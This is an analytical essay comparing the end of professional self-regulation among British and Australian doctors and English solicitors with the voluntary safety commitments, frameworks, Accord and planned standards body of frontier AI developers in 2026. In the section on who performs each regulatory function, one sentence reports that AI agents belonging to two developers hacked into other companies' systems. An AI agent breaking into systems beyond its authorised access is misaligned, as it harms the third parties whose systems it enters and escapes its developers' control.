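# What the end of professional self-regulation suggests for AI industry self-governance

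## What professional self-regulation was and why governments allowed it

Doctors and lawyers in several countries once regulated themselves. Since about 2000, governments have replaced self-regulation or put it under outside supervision, often after a scandal and a public inquiry. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models now run their own safety regimes, mostly by choice. Does the history of these professions predict how those regimes will end, and would the reforms that governments imposed on doctors and lawyers work on AI companies?

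In professional self-regulation, an occupation sets its own standards, controls who may enter and disciplines its members, usually with powers granted by statute. *Still Special After All These Years?* (Boon and Semple, 2022), which compares how countries regulate lawyers, applies a stricter test, under which the people who make the regulatory decisions must belong to the occupation and answer only to other members, if they answer to anyone. The standard examples are two British bodies, the General Medical Council (GMC) and the Law Society. Parliament created the GMC in 1858 to keep a register of doctors. The Law Society is the professional body of solicitors in England and Wales, the lawyers who advise clients and prepare cases that barristers traditionally argue in court.

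### The bargain

Scholars of the professions describe self-regulation as part of an exchange between a profession and society. Lester's *The Development of Self-Regulation in Four UK Professional Communities* cites two versions. In Gorman's, society frees a profession from outside regulation, and the profession agrees to regulate its members' conduct. In Marquand's, the profession also gets a degree of monopoly over its work, and in return it serves the public interest.

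Parliament wrote medical self-regulation into law in the *Medical Act 1858*, after what the Health Foundation's *The General Medical Council* calls a lengthy campaign to abolish quackery. The Act's stated purpose was modest: to help people who needed medical aid tell qualified practitioners from unqualified ones. Unregistered healers could still treat patients, but the Act took away much of what made the work pay. They could not sue for fees, sign medical certificates required by statute, or serve as medical officers in the army, the navy, prisons, workhouses or any hospital not supported wholly by voluntary contributions. Anyone who falsely took the title of physician or doctor of medicine risked a fine of up to £20.

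In return, the profession disciplined its members. The council could strike off a doctor who had been convicted of a crime, or whom it judged, after inquiry, guilty of "infamous Conduct in any professional Respect". Doctors also paid up to £2 or £5 to join the register, depending on when they had qualified, and these fees, together with fines and sales of the register, covered the council's costs.

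Medical institutions had most of the control. Colleges, apothecaries' bodies and universities chose seventeen members of the first council, the Crown nominated six, and the council elected its president. But the state kept some control. If a college's examinations were too weak, the council could only report this to the Privy Council, a body of royal advisers that included ministers. The Privy Council then decided whether the college's diplomas should still count for registration. The council also submitted its accounts to Parliament every year. So even at its foundation the GMC did not quite meet Boon and Semple's test.

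The 1858 Act contained no general duty to protect patients. Patient protection became an explicit objective in the legislation only in 2002, according to the Gosport Independent Panel's *Appendix 1*, an account of the GMC's processes by a panel that examined events at an English hospital. For most of the GMC's history, then, the public's protection depended on what doctors themselves considered infamous conduct.

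Lawyers' privileges vary more from country to country. Boon and Semple report that licensed lawyers in the United States and Canada hold a legal monopoly on all "practice of law", including advice. In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice, and the law reserves only courtroom advocacy and a few other functions. Solicitors there lost their traditional hold on conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property, when a new licensed occupation entered the market in 1987.

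### The functions a self-regulator held together

Paton, in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a 2008 article on the future of lawyers' self-regulation, reduces the idea to setting standards, monitoring compliance and enforcing the standards. Boon and Semple divide the work by stage instead, into admission, practice and discipline. For the reforms that came later it helps to cut more finely and list five functions:

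- admitting members and keeping the register;
- writing the standards of conduct;
- investigating complaints;
- adjudicating, which means deciding, after hearing both sides, whether a member broke a rule and what follows;
- advocacy, the promotion of members' interests, as a trade union or lobby group does it.

The GMC held the first four. It left advocacy to the British Medical Association, which *Structural Types of Professional Regulation* (Chellew and Roberts, 2016) describes as primarily a union and lobby group. The Law Society admitted solicitors, wrote their rules, handled complaints against them and also lobbied for them, but from 1974 a separate Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal heard serious charges. The GMC was therefore open to the suspicion that it was both prosecutor and judge, and the Law Society to the suspicion that it could not police the people it lobbied for. Paton traces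 the 2007 legislation that ended the Society's regulatory role to a perception that it had given up regulating in favour of lobbying.

The GMC wrote the standards for doctors, kept the register and judged complaints. If a patient's family complained about a surgeon in 1990, the Council's own rules, *The General Medical Council Preliminary Proceedings Committee and Professional Conduct Committee (Procedure)* (1988), required them to provide a sworn statement, which a health authority did not have to do. The Council's president, or another member in the president's place, read the papers and could close the case without giving the family reasons. If the case continued, the Council wrote to the surgeon inviting an explanation, and a Preliminary Proceedings Committee met in private to decide whether to send it further. A Professional Conduct Committee then heard the charge and decided whether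 it amounted to "serious professional misconduct", the phrase that had replaced "infamous conduct". If it did, the committee could strike the surgeon off the register.

Doctors filled most of the seats on the conduct committee. In December 1994 it had 34 members, of whom 22 were elected and eight were lay members, people without a registrable medical qualification, according to a judgment reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research service. As a safeguard, a president who meant to sit on the committee had to leave the first reading of complaints to someone else, but that person was another member of the same Council. The arrangement came under challenge after the GMC tried two heart surgeons, James Wisheart and Janardan Dhasmana, and John Roylance, the former chief executive of their hospital trust, over what HSJ's *Case notes* calls the Bristol baby deaths case. The president chaired the hearing,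 and one of the issues in Medical Law Reports' *Roylance v General Medical Council* (1999) was whether his conduct of it gave an appearance of bias. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from the GMC, dismissed Roylance's appeal.

### Why governments accepted it

The oldest argument for self-regulation is expertise. Boon and Semple summarise the sociologist Eliot Freidson's account of the professions' claim that only peers can judge a practitioner's performance. Patients and clients mostly cannot, and economists call such services credence goods because buyers struggle to assess the quality of what they have bought. The argument is strong when a complaint depends on whether a surgeon chose a reasonable operation. It is a much weaker defence of self-regulation as a whole, since judging whether a professional body answered a family's letter promptly, or whether a doctor lied, takes no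 medical training.

A second argument for self-regulation was that regulators can see little of what professionals do. The Bristol Inquiry's *Professional regulation* records Sir Donald Irvine, the GMC's president, making this argument to the public inquiry into children's heart surgery at Bristol. He said that most medical decisions happen in relative privacy and nobody can supervise the millions of them, so the system has to shape the culture of doctors to get them to do the right thing unwatched. Freidson's account of professionalism similarly relies on a long training that teaches practitioners to put the client ahead of profit. Whether the training achieves this is an empirical question, and much of the criticism of the professions is that it does not.

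Self-regulation also saved governments money and effort. Under the 1858 Act, doctors' fees paid the running costs of regulation. More generally, Chellew and Roberts argue that a government regulator has limited resources and limited influence over professional norms, and that no statutory regime can be detailed enough to keep up with changes in medical practice. They use this to explain why professional associations still set standards in Britain and Australia, even under extensive state regulation.

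Lawyers can make an argument for self-regulation that doctors cannot, because lawyers defend people against the state, and a state that can take away their licences can weaken that defence. Terence Halliday and Lucien Karpik are the scholars most associated with the claim that independent legal professions helped to bring about liberal constitutional government. Boon and Semple describe cases of states controlling lawyers or trying to. In Vietnam, where the state controls discipline, lawyers must report their clients' crimes and refrain from criticising the state. In 2008 Vladimir Putin tried to widen the Russian government's power to disbar advocates who were defending his rival Mikhail Khodorkovsky. Boon and Semple conclude that independent professions are "imperfect indicators" of the rule of law, though they see some connection. The cases show why ministers should not control lawyers'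 discipline, but not that lawyers should control it, because a regulator can be independent of both.

### The case against

An occupation that regulates itself can use its rules to keep out competitors. Adam Smith made this objection in 1776, and Boon and Semple trace it through to modern critics. Magali Larson's 1977 work and Richard Abel's studies of lawyers describe a "professional project" to control the market and gain the income and standing that come with control. The American Bar Association, for example, used its power over legal credentials to restrain the profession's growth from the 1920s to the 1970s. Ghana's universities award about 1,000 law degrees a year, but until recently the one school that graduates must pass through to practise admitted only 250. There is better evidence that professions wanted to limit competition than that they succeeded. Lawyers could not stop universities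 from opening law schools, and Boon and Semple find that attempts to restrict numbers have failed in most jurisdictions.

In medicine, the most damaging charge against self-regulation was leniency. Dame Janet Smith led the inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients. She concluded in 2004 that the GMC's culture had "focused too much on being fair to doctors", according to the Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog*. In law, discipline looks more selective. Abel found that lawyers who practise alone or in small firms are overrepresented in disciplinary proceedings. Harry Arthurs, a Canadian legal scholar, described in 1998 an "ethical economy" in which professional bodies pursue the cases that bring the profession the highest return at the least risk.

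In Abel's account from the late 1980s, disciplinary procedures did not cover what clients most often complained about (rudeness, delay and cost), and the professional bodies dismissed a large share of the remaining complaints without a hearing. The GMC similarly said in its early 1980s guidance that it was not "ordinarily concerned with errors in diagnosis or treatment". A committee had to find serious misconduct, proven beyond reasonable doubt as in a criminal court. Until 1997 the Council had no specific power to act on a doctor's poor performance. Irvine conceded to the Bristol Inquiry that this had "left the public exposed", and that a system that acts only on complaints cannot prevent harm.

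He still maintained that self-regulation worked and that its critics had to show with evidence that some alternative would protect the public better. The GMC also argued that its statute limited what it could do. This matters because an independent regulator with the same narrow powers and the same standard of proof would have missed many of the same bad doctors. But the GMC's passivity was also partly its own choice. Irvine agreed that the law had not stopped the Council from writing to the author of a critical press report to ask whether he wished to make a complaint. The nurses' regulator, which also worked under statute, did write to hospital managers about day-to-day problems.

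### Four arrangements, and what a statute adds

Self-regulation is one of four ways to supervise an occupation. The table uses Chellew and Roberts's classification, and they stress that real regimes usually mix the four.

| Arrangement | Who does the regulating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The occupation's own body writes and applies the rules | The Law Society before 2007 |
| Co-regulation | A statute gives professional associations a defined share of the work inside a government regime | UK financial planners in 2016: the state regulator authorised them, and accredited associations certified their professional standing each year |
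| Direct state regulation | A government department or state regulator writes and enforces the rules | Lawyers in Egypt and the Persian Gulf states, where the profession gives technical advice at most |
| Meta-regulation | A body supervises other regulators and leaves practitioners to them | The UK's Professional Standards Authority, which in 2016 oversaw nine health regulators, the GMC among them |

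There is disagreement about what counts as self-regulation. A 2007 law moved the regulation of English solicitors to a separate body that the Law Society had set up. The International Bar Association still counts this as self-regulation, because a professional body created the regulator. Boon and Semple call it a step towards state regulation, because the professional body may no longer influence what the regulator does. Self-regulation was still common among lawyers in 2016. According to the Association's survey, national or local bars controlled discipline in 116 of 217 jurisdictions and rules of practice in 131 of 219, but admission in only 93 of 223.

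Some self-regulating bodies hold statutory powers, while others are purely voluntary. Most of the 400 or so professional groups in Britain are voluntary, according to Lester. Landscape architects have a chartered institute, an ethical code and a qualifying examination, yet anyone may do the work. About 3,500 people conserve works of art and other heritage objects, and just over 800 of them hold the main professional body's qualification. A member expelled from a voluntary body loses a professional credential but not the legal right to work. When the GMC strikes off a doctor, there are legal consequences, although the Bristol Inquiry noted that the doctor could in theory go on treating people without claiming to be registered. A statute also imposes duties that members cannot drop when they become inconvenient. The GMC, for example, could not stop sending its accounts to Parliament.

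AI developers' safety policies are voluntary. No law gives the companies a protected title in exchange for good conduct, and no professional council can remove one from a register. Voluntary schemes are not always weak. The British state let engineers keep theirs because it judged the system robust enough. According to Lester, whether such schemes bind depends on how easily someone can make a living outside them, and so on whether clients and employers insist on the qualification.

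## How the AI industry governs itself at the end of 2026

The AI industry's voluntary scheme is weak by Lester's test, because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do not need an industry body's certificate to sell them. Since 2023 these developers have made promises to governments, written their own safety policies to go with them, and signed two more sets of promises in the autumn of 2026. Three of the developers also plan a common standards body, which would be the first part of the scheme to look much like a professional regulator.

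### Promises to governments, 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

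Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments, so academics did it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero for protecting their model weights. Those zeros may understate the companies' security, since a company can guard its weights well and say little about how, but outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise they cannot check.

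Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research and shares good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is the closest thing the industry has had to a professional association, but companies can operate without joining it, and it has no disciplinary committee.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, made more specific promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define in it the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. Governments and other outsiders could advise on the thresholds, but each company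 set its own.

### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Typically the company names a capability, such as giving a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon, and tests new models for it during development. If a model has the capability, or the company cannot rule that out, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model and, for the most dangerous capabilities, before training it further.

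Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with such policies by the end of 2025. California now requires large developers to publish one, though the companies still write the policies themselves.

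The frameworks do affect what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had passed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it released the model under stricter protections than it had used before. But Anthropic itself had written the threshold, judged the test results and chosen the protections. Doctors on a GMC conduct committee at least judged somebody else's conduct. A developer applying its own framework answers to no other developer, so it does not meet Boon and Semple's strict test of self-regulation, which requires members of an occupation to answer to other members.

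A developer can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on disclosure, through a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets out goals for Anthropic's safety work and Risk Reports that assess the dangers of its models.

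Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not passed the regulation it had hoped would follow the early policies. A single company could not achieve some of the safeguards for the highest capability levels on its own. Its main argument was that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

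Critics saw the change as a retreat. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR told TIME magazine that without a fixed threshold, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The new policy also seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed and which make no exception for a company that is losing its lead.

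Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, and other developers have accepted a version of it. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But any developer can make this argument about the others, so it weakens every promise that a company makes alone. It also supports rules that bind all competitors at once. A professional register applied the same rules to every doctor on it, so in principle no registered doctor could win patients by ignoring them.

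### The Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now uses for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

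The document is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company is to set up. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates for the four layers, according to a White House statement reported by CNA, a Singaporean news outlet.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date set on 3 December |
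|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
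| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the internal and external checkers, and make sure problems are fixed | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards for internal controls are due. Until those standards exist, auditors will have little to audit against except each company's existing framework. None of these deadlines had passed by early December 2026, so it is too early to know whether the companies will meet them.

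The Accord has no legal force. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, described the commitments as voluntary. Even the December dates are "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord", according to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

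The Accord contains very little mutual oversight, although Trump said the companies were "really going to be policing each other". Each company checks its own models, picks its own auditor and reports to a committee of its own board. The companies' only joint work is regular meetings to develop standards and best practices. Google has no say under the Accord over what OpenAI does, whereas doctors on the GMC could strike a colleague off the register.

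According to the National Law Review, the document also has no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It does not set qualifications for auditors, define their independence or prescribe how they should test, and the companies need not publish the results. Disputes over who pays evaluators and what they may see therefore remain unresolved. California has begun to fill part of this gap with two new laws on independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

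The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more optimistic. It argues that because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that breaks them. It also sees an advantage in letting companies choose an auditor without a government licence, since licensing has its own problems. A public promise can become a legal liability, but the FTC argument works best when a company openly fails to do what it promised, for example by hiring no auditor at all. A company that hired a lenient auditor would have done what the Accord asks, since the Accord sets no standard for the audit. The institute also points out that a new developer that never signed would face no clear consequence for ignoring the Accord, and that nobody has said which sanctions the government could use against a signatory.

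The signatories accepted that the arrangement might not stay voluntary: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The government is still working out its own role. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. It has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to evaluate the risks in three areas, including "model control and accountability".

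### The Paris call

In November 2026 a second group of governments and companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and reports that ten AI companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models and to follow common technical standards.

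The Paris call's promise to shut systems down is more specific than anything in the Accord. But the governments of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign the call, and BetaKit reports that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed both documents, Google and Meta only the Accord, and Mistral and Cohere only the Paris call. So a developer's promises depend on which documents it chose to sign, whereas every doctor in Britain who wanted to call himself registered had to accept the same council.

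### The plan for a Standards Authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US organisation that would be closer to a regulator and would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers and is itself supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

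On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from this proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Most other information about the project comes from anonymous sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead "without government oversight" and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) repeated these details on the technology site The Next Web, which had not verified them independently.

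The companies had first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled. Stan writes that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Both could be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The lack of a supervisor was therefore not simply the three companies' choice, since the government had declined, at least for the time being, to provide one.

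李 gives the fullest list of what SAFA would do:

- support testing by third parties before a developer releases a model;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- work out how the companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors and audit organisations.

The third item is close to an admission that promises made since 2023 still lack a shared meaning. The fourth would fill the largest gap in the Accord, but the body certifying the auditors would belong to some of the companies they audit.

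The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, how it would divide that work with the Commerce Department's testing centre, or what the membership rules will be. There is no public account of SAFA's enforcement powers. The group has discussed candidates for the top posts, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, METR's founder Beth Barnes, but it had not formally approached everyone on the list. No launch had been reported by early December 2026.

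If SAFA starts in the form reported, it would be under less outside control than the GMC was in 1858, when the Crown, the Privy Council and Parliament each had some power over it. It would also be under less outside control than FINRA, because the reported plan includes the industry body from Hassabis's model but not the agency above it.

Some smaller companies object, as Adam Smith would have, that the plan could let the leading developers limit competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. There is no evidence yet that SAFA would shut rivals out. According to 李, the first evaluations would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open-source models, so the founders would carry the burden at first. Rivals would have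 more to fear if customers or governments began to require SAFA's approval, because its founders would already have written the tests. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made a different criticism, that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body mainly to answer public worry.

### Who does what

The promises overlap a good deal and focus on writing standards and checking for problems inside the company. The other functions of a professional self-regulator are mostly missing. When a family complained about a surgeon in 1990, the GMC had to read the complaint, however badly it then handled the case. Reuters has reported that AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems in 2026. A company hacked this way can complain to the developer, go to the authorities or sue, but no industry body will accept and judge its complaint.

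Developers accept more scrutiny than doctors did in one respect, because outside testers can examine some models before release, whereas the GMC mostly waited for complaints. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a personal blog post, describes a federal scheme under which companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department has its own testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But a company can decline a voluntary test, which a medical student could not do with a final examination. The centre's independence is also in doubt. According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report, its officials now informally report to a White House office outside their own department.

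The table sets the five functions of a professional self-regulator beside whoever performs them for frontier AI. "Nobody" marks an empty cell.

| Function | Doctors in Britain, about 1990 | Frontier AI, early December 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting members and keeping the register | The GMC | Nobody | SAFA would define which models need evaluation; its membership rules are undecided |
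| Writing standards | The GMC | Each developer for itself, in its safety framework; the Frontier Model Forum shares good practice | Minimum internal standards under the Accord by 31 January 2027; common standards from SAFA |
| Investigating complaints | The GMC | Nobody; developers look into their own incidents, sometimes with external evaluators | Auditors under the Accord by 31 December 2026, to check controls rather than hear complaints; incident-reporting rules from SAFA |
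| Adjudicating, and deciding what follows | The GMC's Professional Conduct Committee | Nobody | Nobody; each board committee under the Accord would oversee only its own company |
| Advocacy | The British Medical Association | The companies themselves | No change reported |

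## Did scandal and inquiry end self-regulation? The cases compared

Some scandals ended professional self-regulation and others did not, and English solicitors lost theirs mainly for other reasons. In 1990 the General Medical Council performed four of a self-regulator's five functions, and doctors elected most of its members. By 2009 they elected none of them. The usual explanation for such changes is that a scandal exposes a profession's failure, an inquiry explains it, and the government imposes oversight. Paton argues that for lawyers in England, Australia and the United States, dramatic change took a combination of scandal, strong political leadership and intense public scrutiny. If either explanation is reliable, a serious accident caused by an AI model would probably lead to a regulator for frontier AI developers, but the professions' record does not fit either one neatly.

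### Bristol

Between 1984 and 1995, surgeons at the Bristol Royal Infirmary performed complex heart operations on children. The Bristol Inquiry's *Final Report*, published in 2001 by a panel under the law professor Ian Kennedy, estimated that from 1991 to 1995, between 30 and 35 more babies under one died after open-heart surgery there than would have died in a typical English unit. In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, the death rate there was roughly double that elsewhere.

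The first concerns about the service date from 1986–87, and people inside the hospital were raising them too from 1988. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to the chief executive in 1990, then collected figures and showed them to more and more colleagues. By 1992 a member and an official of the national group that oversaw such specialist units had evidence of the high mortality but did not share it with the whole group. The hospital formally stopped the operations only in 1995. In 1998 the GMC struck off one surgeon and the former chief executive, and barred the other surgeon from operating on children for three years. Frank Dobson, the health secretary, announced the public inquiry on 18 June that year, according to the National Archives' *The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry Website*. The profession did discipline its members, but more than a decade after the first concerns.

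Kennedy's panel, which heard from 577 witnesses, 238 of them parents, did not put most of the blame on the GMC. It found that nobody outside the hospital was checking the quality of the surgery. The national group thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were doing it, while the college thought it was the job of the group or the hospital trust. The panel also found a "club culture" in the hospital, with too much power in a few hands.

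Kennedy's panel proposed leaving the GMC in place. Employers would deal first with poor performance, and the GMC would still decide whether a doctor stayed on the register. The panel also wanted a new council to coordinate the GMC, the nurses' regulator and the others. It described this council as "in effect, the body currently proposed in 'The NHS Plan'", which the government had published in July 2000, a year before the panel reported. Parliament created the council in 2002, and it began work in 2003. That year the GMC's own council shrank to 35 members, 14 of them lay, so doctors kept their majority.

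The GMC had also started to change before Kennedy reported. Evidence to the Bristol Inquiry from the GMC's president, Sir Donald Irvine, shows that the Council itself asked Parliament for wider powers to suspend doctors under investigation, and got them in 2000. Ministers accepted most of the panel's other ideas, according to the Health Foundation, but refused to make the National Patient Safety Agency more independent or to have whole hospital trusts periodically validated. Both changes would have limited the state's control of its own health service.

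### Shipman

Harold Shipman, a doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, murdered around 250 patients. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a neighbouring practice, told the coroner that too many of his patients were dying. The police investigated and found nothing, and he killed three more people before his arrest that September. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in January 2000. The government set up Dame Janet Smith's inquiry a year later, and she produced six reports, as the UK government's *Learning from tragedy, keeping patients safe* (2007) recounts.

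The GMC had dealt with Shipman once, in 1976, when it gave him a warning over his drug addiction. Smith found that it was not at fault for letting him go on practising, because it had never received information that he was a danger to patients (*Shipman Inquiry reprimands medical profession*, a news report from 9 December 2004, the day her fifth report came out). An independent regulator with the same information would have had no more reason to stop him.

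The GMC suffered anyway because Smith had looked beyond Shipman. She examined 23 years of its procedures for judging doctors' fitness to practise, according to the *Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry* (2005) by the Health Professions Council, another regulator. Public Finance's *Physicians regulatory body, heal thyself* (2004) called it ironic that her report had little to do with the murders. More than half of her 109 recommendations concerned the GMC. She "only just" stopped short of recommending its abolition, according to The Independent's *Shipman report finds doctors put own interests ahead of patients'*, and had no confidence that its culture would change.

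People disagreed at the time about whether Shipman's crimes justified reforming the GMC. Some argued that he was unique, that any future murderer would find a way round new safeguards, and that the safeguards would damage patients' trust in their doctors. Ministers rejected these arguments in the UK government's *Safeguarding Patients* (2007). But they also conceded that abuse like his would very probably have been noticed sooner under the quality checks the health service had introduced since the crimes, which did not depend on who sat on the GMC.

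The same document answered three other inquiries. One concerned Richard Neale, an obstetrician whose case was better evidence against the GMC because another regulator had already investigated him. He had lost his licence in Canada for incompetent surgery, yet he kept his British registration and worked in Britain for years afterwards. The other two inquiries concerned a family doctor and two psychiatrists who had sexually abused patients. The argument for reform therefore rested on several doctors, and Shipman's murders made it impossible for ministers to ignore.

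The new council still came more than four years after Smith's fifth report. The GMC's new rules on fitness to practise had come into force on 1 November 2004, five weeks before she published it. In early 2005 the health secretary, John Reid, ordered another review (Dyer, 2005, *GMC must protect patients says government minister*). The chief medical officer completed that review in July 2006, and the UK government published *Trust, assurance and safety* (2007), a White Paper (a statement of planned legislation), in February 2007. Parliament passed the Health and Social Care Act in 2008. According to the General Medical Council, its governing council had 24 members from 2009, all appointed, half of them doctors and half lay.

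The White Paper proposed equal numbers of lay and professional members on the GMC's council, as Choudhari (2008) noted with some alarm in *The White Paper and regulatory reforms*. This went further than Smith had asked. The GMC's leaders understood her to have endorsed a medical majority, provided that directly elected members did not form one. The inquiry created the opportunity for reform, and ministers decided how far to go.

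### Bundaberg

Jayant Patel became director of surgery at Bundaberg Base Hospital in Queensland, Australia, in 2003. Oregon's medical board had restricted his practice three years earlier, but Queensland's board registered him without following up a gap in his Oregon papers. Toni Hoffman, the nurse in charge of intensive care, began raising concerns within months. The case became public in March 2005, when a member described it in the state parliament. A journalist soon found the Oregon restrictions through an internet search.

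The state government appointed a commission of inquiry within weeks. A court stopped it that September because its chairman appeared biased, so a second commission, led by the retired judge Geoffrey Davies, finished the work in November. Davies traced the harm to inadequate hospital budgets, careless registration of overseas doctors, failure to check surgeons' competence, poor handling of complaints and a culture of concealment. The medical board was responsible for only some of these failures. A jury later convicted Patel of manslaughter, but Australia's High Court quashed the convictions in 2012.

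Bundaberg was only one reason for the national scheme that replaced Queensland's board. The Productivity Commission, which advises the federal government on economic policy, was already studying the health workforce when the scandal broke. In a report published in January 2006, it recommended a single national registration body, partly because separate state rules made it harder for health workers to move to where they were needed. Australia's governments agreed on a scheme, and Queensland passed the model statute in 2009. The scheme started in July 2010 and replaced some 80 state and territory boards for ten health professions.

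Australia's national registration scheme suits the problem the economists raised better than the problem at Bundaberg. A national register stops a doctor from escaping a bad record by moving between Australian states, but Patel's record was in the United States. The national law lets doctors fill up to two-thirds of the Medical Board of Australia, and health ministers appoint all its members. The profession therefore lost its independence from government but kept much of its influence over decisions.

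### English solicitors

No English lawyer's crimes had an effect comparable to Shipman's. The Law Society did have a scandal in the early 1980s, when it mishandled complaints against Glanville Davies, a former member of its council who had grossly overcharged a client. In response, it set up and paid for a separate complaints bureau in 1986. Parliament did not change the Society's powers.

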